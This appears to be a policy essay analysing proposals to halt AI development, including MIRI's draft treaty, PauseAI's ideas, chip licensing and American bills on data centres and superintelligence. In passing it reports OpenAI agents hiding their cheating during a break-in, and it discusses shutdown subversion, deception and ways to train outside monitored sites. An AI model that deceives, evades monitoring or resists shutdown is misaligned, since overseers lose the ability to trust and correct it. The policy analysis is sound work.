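Other research makes the cap harder to enforce. At least with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore fit a data centre with slow cables so that it could run existing models but not train new ones. If someone worked out how to train over slow connections, this check would stop working. More efficient chips would also make a hidden data centre harder to find, because it would use less electricity.

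### What MIRI's agreement restricts

The agreement restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This includes:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods of training across scattered sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
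- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

A Research Controls division inside the Technical Body, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. The articles don't assign any of the items above to either class, so a chip designer could tell from the agreement that her work was restricted, but not whether she had to report it or stop. The division would classify the items later, and it could also change what counts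 as restricted unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

Checking compliance would mostly mean tracking people. Each country would have an agency that knows the researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the wider pool of researchers is much larger.

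Inspectors would also have some evidence from training runs. Monitored runs may use only methods from the approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Research that made a chatbot 5% cheaper to run by changing its training method would be restricted under the September wording, but probably not under the November wording, unless the division considers a 5% saving dramatic.

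### Where the line falls

The November wording defines capability research by its effect, which nobody knows for certain until the research is done. PauseAI's proposal has the same problem because it covers models "expected" to exceed GPT-4. A definition based on purpose would be easier to apply, but a company could then describe almost any research as safety work or medicine. A definition based on subject, which the September draft uses for other kinds of AI, covers a lot of harmless work.

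A university group that finds a training method needing 10% less compute for the same result could reasonably say that this is no dramatic reduction. But if ten groups each find such a method and the savings combine, training takes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original compute. That is nearly the threefold reduction Scher and colleagues expect in a year. A division that judged each project separately might allow all ten. The approved list would limit the damage, since nobody could lawfully use the new methods in a run above 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body added them to the list.

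Training across distant sites is easier to classify. A company might want to train one model in two data centres declared to inspectors, but a method that works over a slow connection between declared sites would also work between hidden ones. The agreement allows groups of up to 16 H100 chips to stay outside monitored facilities. One such group would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while a hundred of them, linked without any loss of speed, would need about a week. The agreement forbids owners to link small groups in this way, but inspectors might not notice if they did. The division would almost have to ban the method, even if the company had no intention of evading the agreement.

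The hardest case is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which researchers pursue largely to make AI easier to check and control. Suppose a team finds that half of a model's parts do nothing useful, and that leaving them out would halve the cost of training. The September draft invites countries to fund interpretability research, but neither version exempts it in the article on restricted research, so the team's work would become unlawful once it produced this result.

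Under both versions, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. The team would presumably have to report its finding and otherwise keep it secret, including any part that would help others check their own models. If this happened often, the agreement would slow the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow time for. Scher and colleagues could reduce the problem by letting approved safety researchers share restricted results with one another, but their articles don't provide for this.

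### Limiting publication instead

In 2024, PauseAI suggested a milder measure, that governments consider limiting the publication of training algorithms and of "runtime improvements" that get more out of finished models. It listed this as a long-term policy, to prepare for when someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. Its main worry was that a single published algorithm could suddenly make everyone's models more capable, and it also mentioned methods for decentralised training.

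Under this limit on publication, a company that discovered a better training method could still use it, but its rivals would have to discover it themselves. The limit would therefore slow the spread of methods more than their discovery, although discovery would slow somewhat too, because researchers could no longer build on each other's work. Leading companies would have to change the least because they already keep many of their methods secret, while universities and companies that publish openly would have to change much more. A regulator trying to lower a compute cap as methods improve would also know less about those methods, unless companies had to report them in confidence.

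MIRI's agreement bans both the research and its publication. The university group with the 10% saving could still use its method and look for the next one if only a publication limit applied, but it would have to stop if the division classed the work as banned.

### Objections and precedents

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but a new idea may need only a few people with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that this is true of small groups developing other kinds of AI. They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could start with funding and publication and make dangerous work socially unacceptable. This is a good answer for steady progress, which takes many people, but a weaker one for sudden jumps, because one small group could make the next one.

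Training methods also have many uses. Scher and colleagues hope their restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be somewhat broad within it. Their exemption for applications would protect a hospital that trains a familiar kind of model on new scans, but it might not protect one that invents a better way to train such models if the method also improves general models.

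Many countries protect publication as free speech. The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite for restricting it is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment. The precedent also differs from AI because the government controlled most of the relevant knowledge in 1946, whereas knowledge of AI is already spread across the private sector, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

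Restrictions on research have other precedents. A 1951 law lets US agencies forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and American arms rules restricted cryptography until 1996. A government-funded centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects, and Scher and colleagues think AI researchers who lose their work might need similar help. They also suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

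PauseAI compares its suggestion to bans on illegal pornography. The comparison doesn't help much, because officials can usually recognise such material when they see it, whereas to judge a new algorithm they would have to work out what it could do in a large training run. The free-speech objection is also a particular problem for PauseAI's suggestion, which restricts only publication.

### When an AI agent does the research

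A company could have an existing model work overnight as an agent, designing and running small experiments on training methods with little supervision. MIRI's agreement would cover this, since governments must prevent banned research by "any entity" in their territory. But interviews and employment records would reveal very little, and an inspector watching the chips might see only an existing model running, which is permitted. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check whether anyone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In 2025 they could leave this problem for later because models did not yet seem capable of contributing much.

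By late 2026, agents were doing a substantial part of the work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how far coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
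|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from their choosing more suitable tasks.

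People still supplied much of the research judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised their agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

Agents make some research measurable under a halt, because their work uses compute that a company can record and an inspector can check, whereas nobody can meter a person's ideas. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and the company valued the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that the value of this use had recently been growing at that rate.

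A government could therefore limit the compute used for research instead of banning particular ideas. Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of compute for improving capabilities works this way, and some pacing plans would limit the speed of AI-run research. A compute limit would cover experiments devised by people or agents, and would need no list of forbidden subjects. To be effective, it should include the compute that runs the agents. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep its agents, so a limit on experiments alone would leave out something researchers value highly.

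But a meter shows how much compute an agent used, not whether it was testing a safeguard or improving a training method. A limit on all agent use would therefore restrict safety and alignment work too, and OpenAI's measure of contributions to that work rose 77% between January and September 2026. Exempting safety work would again require a definition of capability research.

A limit on one kind of experiment may also just shift compute to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, says that the company required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments in August. Over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased compute for other models replaced about 85% of that, so by these figures the total fell by only about 2%. If a government had imposed the same restriction to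 slow research, it would have changed which models OpenAI experimented on but hardly reduced the amount of experimenting.

Even a limit on all of a company's research compute would miss experiments on chips that nobody monitors. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored could run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in about 18 hours, or almost 500 of them in a year. A small group with its own AI agent could use them to look for better methods without much help.

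## What would stopping data centres and chip supply halt?

Some proposals target hardware because a government can count chips and buildings even when it cannot tell what researchers are working on. These proposals might stop companies from building data centres, stop factories from making chips, or control how owners use their chips.

The main American bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop data centre construction. He introduced it in the Senate on 25 March, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed in June with a House bill of the same name (2026), which had nine cosponsors. Her draft of it has the same definition, halt and export controls as his bill. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* called the legislation unlikely to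 advance in either chamber. But after the midterm elections in November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Supporters want a data centre moratorium for different reasons. Many voters worry about electricity bills and the environment, and a moratorium addresses their concerns as soon as construction stops. Sanders's office also called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would pause development only if companies need new data centres to build better AI.

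### Two ways to count as an AI data centre

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a data centre is all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items that one owner or operator has on a single site or on connected sites. It counts as an AI data centre if either of these is true:

- it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale";
- it has a power capacity above 20 megawatts, and is designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

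The law firm Troutman (2026) summarised this as a halt on data centres that demand 20 megawatts or more, but left out the test based on AI use, which has no minimum size, and the condition about racks and cooling. A 25-megawatt weather-forecasting supercomputer with liquid cooling would count as an AI data centre even if it never ran an AI model. A 30-megawatt hall of ordinary web servers would not count if it had air cooling and 10 kilowatts per rack.

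The bill doesn't define "at scale". Training a frontier model surely qualifies, but "operation" at scale could refer to the number of chips used or the number of people served. A hospital group might use only a few dozen chips to read scans for a million patients. The Secretary of Energy could investigate the group, but the bill doesn't expressly let the Secretary define the phrase, so a court might have to.

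The words "are used" are also a problem, because a building under construction is not yet in use. A company building a 15-megawatt training centre could argue that the building was not yet an AI data centre. Once training began there, the site would qualify and the owner could no longer upgrade it. The drafters could fix this by adding "or intended to be used".

### What 20 megawatts can train

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Powering each chip's share of the server, networking and cooling roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 chips.

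Each chip has a top speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it stores numbers in 16 bits. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed:

14,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

10²⁵ ÷ (5.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or 21 days

A data centre just under the power limit could therefore reach PauseAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws and bills, in about seven months. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the same 20 megawatts will train larger models each year. Power is thus a poor measure of what a company can train, though it is a good measure of the burden on the electricity grid. The bill uses the vague words "at scale" to cover smaller sites.

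A company might also build ten 19-megawatt data centres in ten towns. The bill counts sites as one data centre if they are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". If a fibre-optic cable counts as a connection, the ten sites are one 190-megawatt data centre, but that reading would also combine nearly everything the company owns into one data centre. If the connection has to be physical, like a shared power supply or a bridge between buildings, the power limit covers none of the ten.

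### Building, upgrading and exporting

From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centres could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to leave half-finished sites as they were. But working data centres could stay open, and their owners could train anything in them. A company could start its largest training run ever the next day. It could also move chips from serving customers to training. Raising the share used for training from a quarter to half would double its training compute without a new building.

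The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions only "new AI data center projects", but the bill also covers existing ones. Since it treats equipment and server racks as part of the data centre, replacing old racks with faster ones looks like an upgrade, while swapping a broken H100 for another H100 looks like a repair. If the H100 were no longer sold and a faster chip had to replace it, the swap would be harder to classify. And if engineers rewrote their software so that chips averaged 50% of top speed instead of 40%, they would gain a quarter more training compute, presumably without legally upgrading the data centre.

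Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years. If a halt barred owners from replacing them with newer models, existing data centres would gradually wear out and the halt would become stricter every year. If it allowed replacement, and new chips did three times as many operations per watt, a company could triple its compute in its existing buildings.

The answer would also affect chip makers, because of the bill's export controls. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, and products containing them, for use in AI data centres or in training or deploying AI at scale. The ban would apply to any country without laws on safety, jobs and the environment comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The United States doesn't have all of these laws, and probably no other country does. Companies could still make AI chips, but if installing new chips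 in an old data centre is an upgrade, and no foreign country qualifies, American companies would have hardly any lawful customers for chips meant for large-scale AI.

Sanders's office says the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but would not stop China from using the chips it makes itself, or any country from using chips it has already bought.

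The bill is weak on enforcement. The Secretary of Energy could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill includes no fines. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering its energy use, water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or what they are used for, though a reader could estimate the number from the energy figures.

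### When construction could resume

Construction could resume once Congress had passed one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of results:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
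- affected communities can reject a data centre;
- the data centres create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress alone would decide, when it voted, whether the laws ensure these things. It could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are therefore best understood as political demands. Whatever Sanders's office calls it, the halt is a ban, because legally only a new law could lift it.

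The safety condition concerns products and their release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally after Congress had met every demand. A rich company could also stockpile chips during the moratorium and install them all at once when it ended, because buying and storing chips is neither construction nor upgrading. Scott Alexander feared something similar with a six-month pause on training.

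### Gathering chips into monitored sites

MIRI's draft agreement would let companies build data centres, but inspectors would have to know where almost all AI chips were and what they were being used for. The rules apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, work together on a task, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. Two servers with eight H100s each are at the limit and may stay outside the system, but a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips into it. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, so the 20-megawatt threshold in the American bill is about 900 times as high.

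Each country would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, register them and gather them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A small company might have to move its chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

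Inside the facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Factories would have to stop making AI chips unless inspectors could track every new one. The United States and China could also agree to limit yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

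### A pause button in the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a compute threshold, which the paper leaves unspecified. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is a co-author. The proposal combines a licence for each chip, its most distinctive part, with a register of chips, checks on cloud customers, export controls and yearly production quotas like those the United States sets for controlled drugs.

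A chip would come with a licence to do a fixed number of operations. After that it would slow down sharply or stop until an authority renewed the licence, even if it had no internet connection. If each licence allowed 10²¹ FLOP, an H100 averaging 40% of its top speed would use it up in about 29 days, so a government that stopped issuing renewals could idle every busy chip within a month. This would also shut down ordinary AI services, because a simple counter would count training and inference alike. An owner could save up unused operations unless the licence also had an expiry date.

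A limit on each chip does not limit a training run, because a company could split the run across many chips. The 14,000 chips in the 20-megawatt data centre would together be allowed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a run of 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this problem and describe a possible remedy, in which a secure processor beside each chip attaches a "receipt" to every result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. This resembles Aguirre's method of counting, but would be automatic.

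These devices don't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to need several years of research. They think companies could add licences to existing chips within about a year through firmware, the software built into the hardware, but skilled engineers might be able to tamper with the firmware.

### Stopping better chips

The long-term policies that PauseAI suggested in 2024 also included limits on advances in hardware. These might cover chip design, lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon), and new kinds of hardware such as quantum computers and photonic chips, which compute with light.

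This policy would stop chips from improving, but factories could keep making the current ones in any quantity. A company could still get ten times the compute by buying ten times as many H100s. It would make little difference until the next generation of chips would otherwise have gone on sale.

| Proposal | Building data centres | Making chips | Using existing chips | When it would affect training |
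|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Stops | Continues | Continues | When the unfinished data centres would have opened |
| MIRI's agreement | Continues under monitoring | Continues where inspectors can track chips | Large training runs stop | At once in law; 120 days to gather the chips |
| Compute Pause Button | Continues | Continues up to a quota | Needs a licence | About a year for firmware, several years for secure hardware |
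| PauseAI's hardware limits | Continues | Continues without better designs | Continues | Probably after several years |

### How much inspectors can see

The case for acting on hardware is that it is hard to hide and comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, come only from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the price of a lithography machine at $200 million and calls ASML one of the most important choke points. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new AI chips from the time they are made.

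Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to locate. A 20-megawatt data centre with 14,000 chips is in the range they expect intelligence agencies to find.

A construction site is even easier to check because a satellite can photograph it, so nobody has to examine a computer. But a building without chips can't be used to train a model, and a satellite image of a working data centre doesn't show whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Inspectors learn more by examining the chips, and more still by examining what the chips are doing, and each step requires more access to companies' secrets.

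Scher and colleagues argue that governments would need to look for old chips because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Others think the search is unnecessary because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but a hidden group of 14,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three weeks, however many monitored chips there were elsewhere. Unmonitored chips are an even bigger problem for a halt on construction, which leaves all existing chips available for training. The paper also considers scrapping the chips and the chip factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. But everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI, and Scher and colleagues thought monitoring could work well enough.

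Better algorithms also weaken hardware limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then a year later the 20-megawatt data centre could match its three-week run in three and a half days. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower their threshold whenever a model used less compute to match an earlier one on a broad set of tests. Lowering the threshold works for a limit on training, but governments can't easily shrink data centres that companies have already built.

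Some of the checks may also become obsolete. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which large-scale training gave comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips. Slow cables, which MIRI's inspectors might use to prevent training, would then be much less of an obstacle.

Limiting the total number of chips has an advantage over limiting training runs, because nobody has to decide which operations count. Discarded experiments, synthetic data and AI agents doing research all need chips, so a company that cannot get more chips has to choose between these uses. The American bill would create this scarcity only if "upgrading" includes installing better chips.

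## Can a ban be defined by what a system is able to do?

Limits on training compute, research and chips are indirect ways of preventing the development of a system that people fear. A government could instead ban the system itself, whatever hardware or methods its developer used.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

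The call doesn't define superintelligence, but its preamble says that many AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and this is presumably what the signatories want to prohibit. That threshold is very high, since a model that only equalled the best human experts at everything would still be lawful.

"Development" could mean only the training run that produces a superintelligence, or all the work that leads up to it. Nobody could identify that training run in advance. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the Statement as a call to stop superintelligence research. Under this broader reading, a ban could cover most of what many leading companies do, since they say superintelligence is their goal.

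The same signatory denied that this was a call for a temporary pause. But the prohibition can be lifted under two conditions, so it is closer to a pause than to a ban, although governments could keep it even after both conditions were met. Nobody is assigned to judge whether they have been met. Scientific consensus might mean 70% of AI researchers or 95%. The public might be that of one country or of the whole world, and its support might be measured through polls, referendums or parliaments. Public buy-in also has little to do with safety, since voters who feared for their jobs could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe. The signatories probably intended this, because the preamble lists economic obsolescence and loss of freedom as concerns alongside extinction.

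### Two halts in one American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary written for the announcement, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a separate pause on "advanced AI development". People who broke or tried to evade either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

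The definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. Two versions appeared on the first day, one in Sanders and Casar's summary and another in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced.

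| Wording | What counts as superintelligence | Does AI that only equals people count? |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Able to "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Yes |
| Press release by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 3 September | Able to "surpass human intelligence" | No |
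| Bill of 23 September, as Stan describes it | Better than people in most domains or tasks | No |

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also reported that the introduced bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. All the American versions have an alternative test, under which a system is also a superintelligence if it is able to overthrow governments or disempower humanity.

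The words "match or" make a large difference. Suppose examiners choose 100 kinds of mental work and find that a model is better than people at 45, equally good at 30 and worse at 25. The summary's definition covers this model because it matches or exceeds people at 75 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range. Under the later wording the model is lawful, because it beats people at only 45, fewer than half.

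The result also depends on which people the examiners compare the model with. A model that matches the average adult at 75 tasks might match the best specialist at only 20. The choice of tasks matters too, because someone who divided programming into 50 tasks could make a good programming model look better than people at most things.

### Would the ban have covered Astra?

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match human reasoning in all areas. If Astra did qualify, and the summary's definition had already been law, OpenAI would have committed a crime by releasing it.

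Brockman's remark would not be enough to show that Astra met the definition in the introduced bill, because someone would have to show that Astra was better than people in most domains. Either definition would give companies a reason to stop describing their models as AGI, and perhaps to avoid tests whose results a prosecutor could use.

The pause on advanced AI would have affected OpenAI more predictably. At first Sanders and Casar left "advanced AI" undefined, and a post on X with over 300,000 views announced a pause on all AI development in the United States. Casar later denied that the bill would pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan reported that the longer summary released with the bill sets the limit at 10²⁵ training operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and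 less than researchers' estimates for GPT-4. During the pause, OpenAI could not have developed a successor to Astra above that limit, whether or not Astra was AGI.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is easier to check than scientific consensus, but it doesn't require any progress on safety. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them in a month and issuing weak rules. Large departments also nearly always have vacancies, so the bill needs a clearer test than "fully staffed".

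After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment. The ban on superintelligence would remain, and only Congress could lift it.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

Sanders and Casar's first definition also covers a system that lacks the prohibited abilities but "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Without these words, a company could train a superintelligence, add a filter that made it refuse difficult questions, and argue that the product it sold was not superintelligent. It could make the same argument if it left out a short final stage of post-training or sold the model without the tools it needed to work at full strength.

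The summary doesn't define "easily". If the modification cost $5 million in post-training, it would be easy for OpenAI and impossible for most universities. A modification can also become easier over time. A model could be lawful in January, then become easy to modify in June because someone published a better method of post-training. Continuing to offer the model would then be a crime, even though its developer had done nothing new.

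Drafters could replace "easily" with a number, such as 1% of the compute used to train the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would then have to judge what another 10²⁴ FLOP of training could achieve. They could find out for certain only by doing the training, which could itself produce a superintelligence. They would do better to rely on expert opinion and the results of similar training on weaker models.

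Neither Stan nor the Associated Press mentions the phrase when describing the introduced bill, so Sanders and Casar may have dropped it. If they did, the bill has a serious loophole for the filtered superintelligence, unless another provision covers it.

### Acting before the ability exists

A ban on development has the same problem as PauseAI's capability test, because it has to stop the developer before anyone can measure what the model can do. If the law punishes only people who meant to build a superintelligence, a company that builds one while expecting an ordinary improvement is innocent. If it punishes anyone whose model turns out to be superintelligent, executives could go to prison for a result they didn't foresee, so the threat of prison wouldn't have deterred them.

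The alternative test, whether a system is able to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply because nobody can safely demonstrate that ability. Examiners would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

The usual remedy is a proxy that developers know in advance, such as training compute, though the same amount of compute produces more capable systems each year. The American bill uses compute to define the pause and to decide who needs a charter. But its permanent ban depends on ability alone, so a superintelligence trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal even though its developer had never needed a charter.

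Another approach is to look for dangerous abilities that might appear earlier. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign that the summary lists for officials to monitor. On 3 September, the sponsors' press release had already listed "subverting shutdown commands" as grounds for a ban, while their summary listed it as an ability for the agency to have removed.

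These differences matter because some existing models already show some of the characteristics. For example, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the July break-in at Hugging Face. If deception alone makes a system illegal, the permanent ban could apply to models that are far from superintelligent. If deception is only a warning sign, those models could stay in use while the department monitored them.

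### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years. He has also wanted an AI agency since at least 2023. But he called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and said it would guarantee that the United States fell behind.

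The summary describes a ban on development and deployment, and doesn't mention research. Marcus may still be right about the ban's effect, since a company can hardly study how to build a superintelligence without doing some of the development. Although Sanders and Casar would have the government seek international agreements, Marcus is also right that the ban would apply in the United States whether or not other countries agreed. When people in the industry raised this objection, Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what China would do.

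Marcus also thought the proposal's approach to benchmarking was naive, and warned that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He didn't explain how, but under the definition a government could choose tasks and human comparisons that classified a critic's model as a superintelligence but not a friend's. Finally, he objected that the sponsors paid too much attention to hypothetical dangers and too little to present ones.

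Supporters answer that AI companies have admitted the danger. Sanders's office quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Some employees of AI companies also back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

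According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has defended the use of a contested definition. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. His comparison works well for a licensing agency, which can refuse doubtful applications, but less well for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because people need to know beforehand what would make them guilty. His point about timing is a good reason for a pause with a compute threshold, but a poor one for a ban that applies only once someone has established what the system can do.

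### Aguirre's conditional wording

Marcus recommended that Sanders and Casar borrow some language from Aguirre. Aguirre's proposal would let developers keep developing narrow tools, and systems they can reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a capable independent authority "with high assurance" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

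This moves the decision to before training and gives the developer the burden of proof. In a doubtful case the project would not go ahead, whereas under the American bill a prosecutor would have to prove that a finished system was superintelligent. Marcus also likes the incentive this gives companies to make progress on safety, since they must do so before building something more powerful. Under a permanent ban, such progress would not allow them to build it unless Congress changed the law.

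Someone still has to predict how a planned system will compare with the frontier. The developer also still has to argue that a model that doesn't exist yet will be safe, using smaller models and plans for containing the large one. The authority might therefore have to give permission in stages and review the model again as it becomes more capable.

Aguirre's categories also leave a gap. A planned general system about as capable as today's best isn't "significantly below" the frontier or "greater" than it, so the wording neither clearly permits it nor sets a condition for it. Requiring a demonstration for every general system that isn't significantly below the frontier would close the gap.

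"Current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day the rule begins, the limit stays fixed. Otherwise, the limit rises whenever the authority approves a stronger model, and every other developer may then build more capable systems without demonstrating anything.

### Leaving time to react

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon once it decided to. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to AI. Its limit would therefore also rule out harmless systems if a skilled team could get from them to a dangerous one within two to three years.

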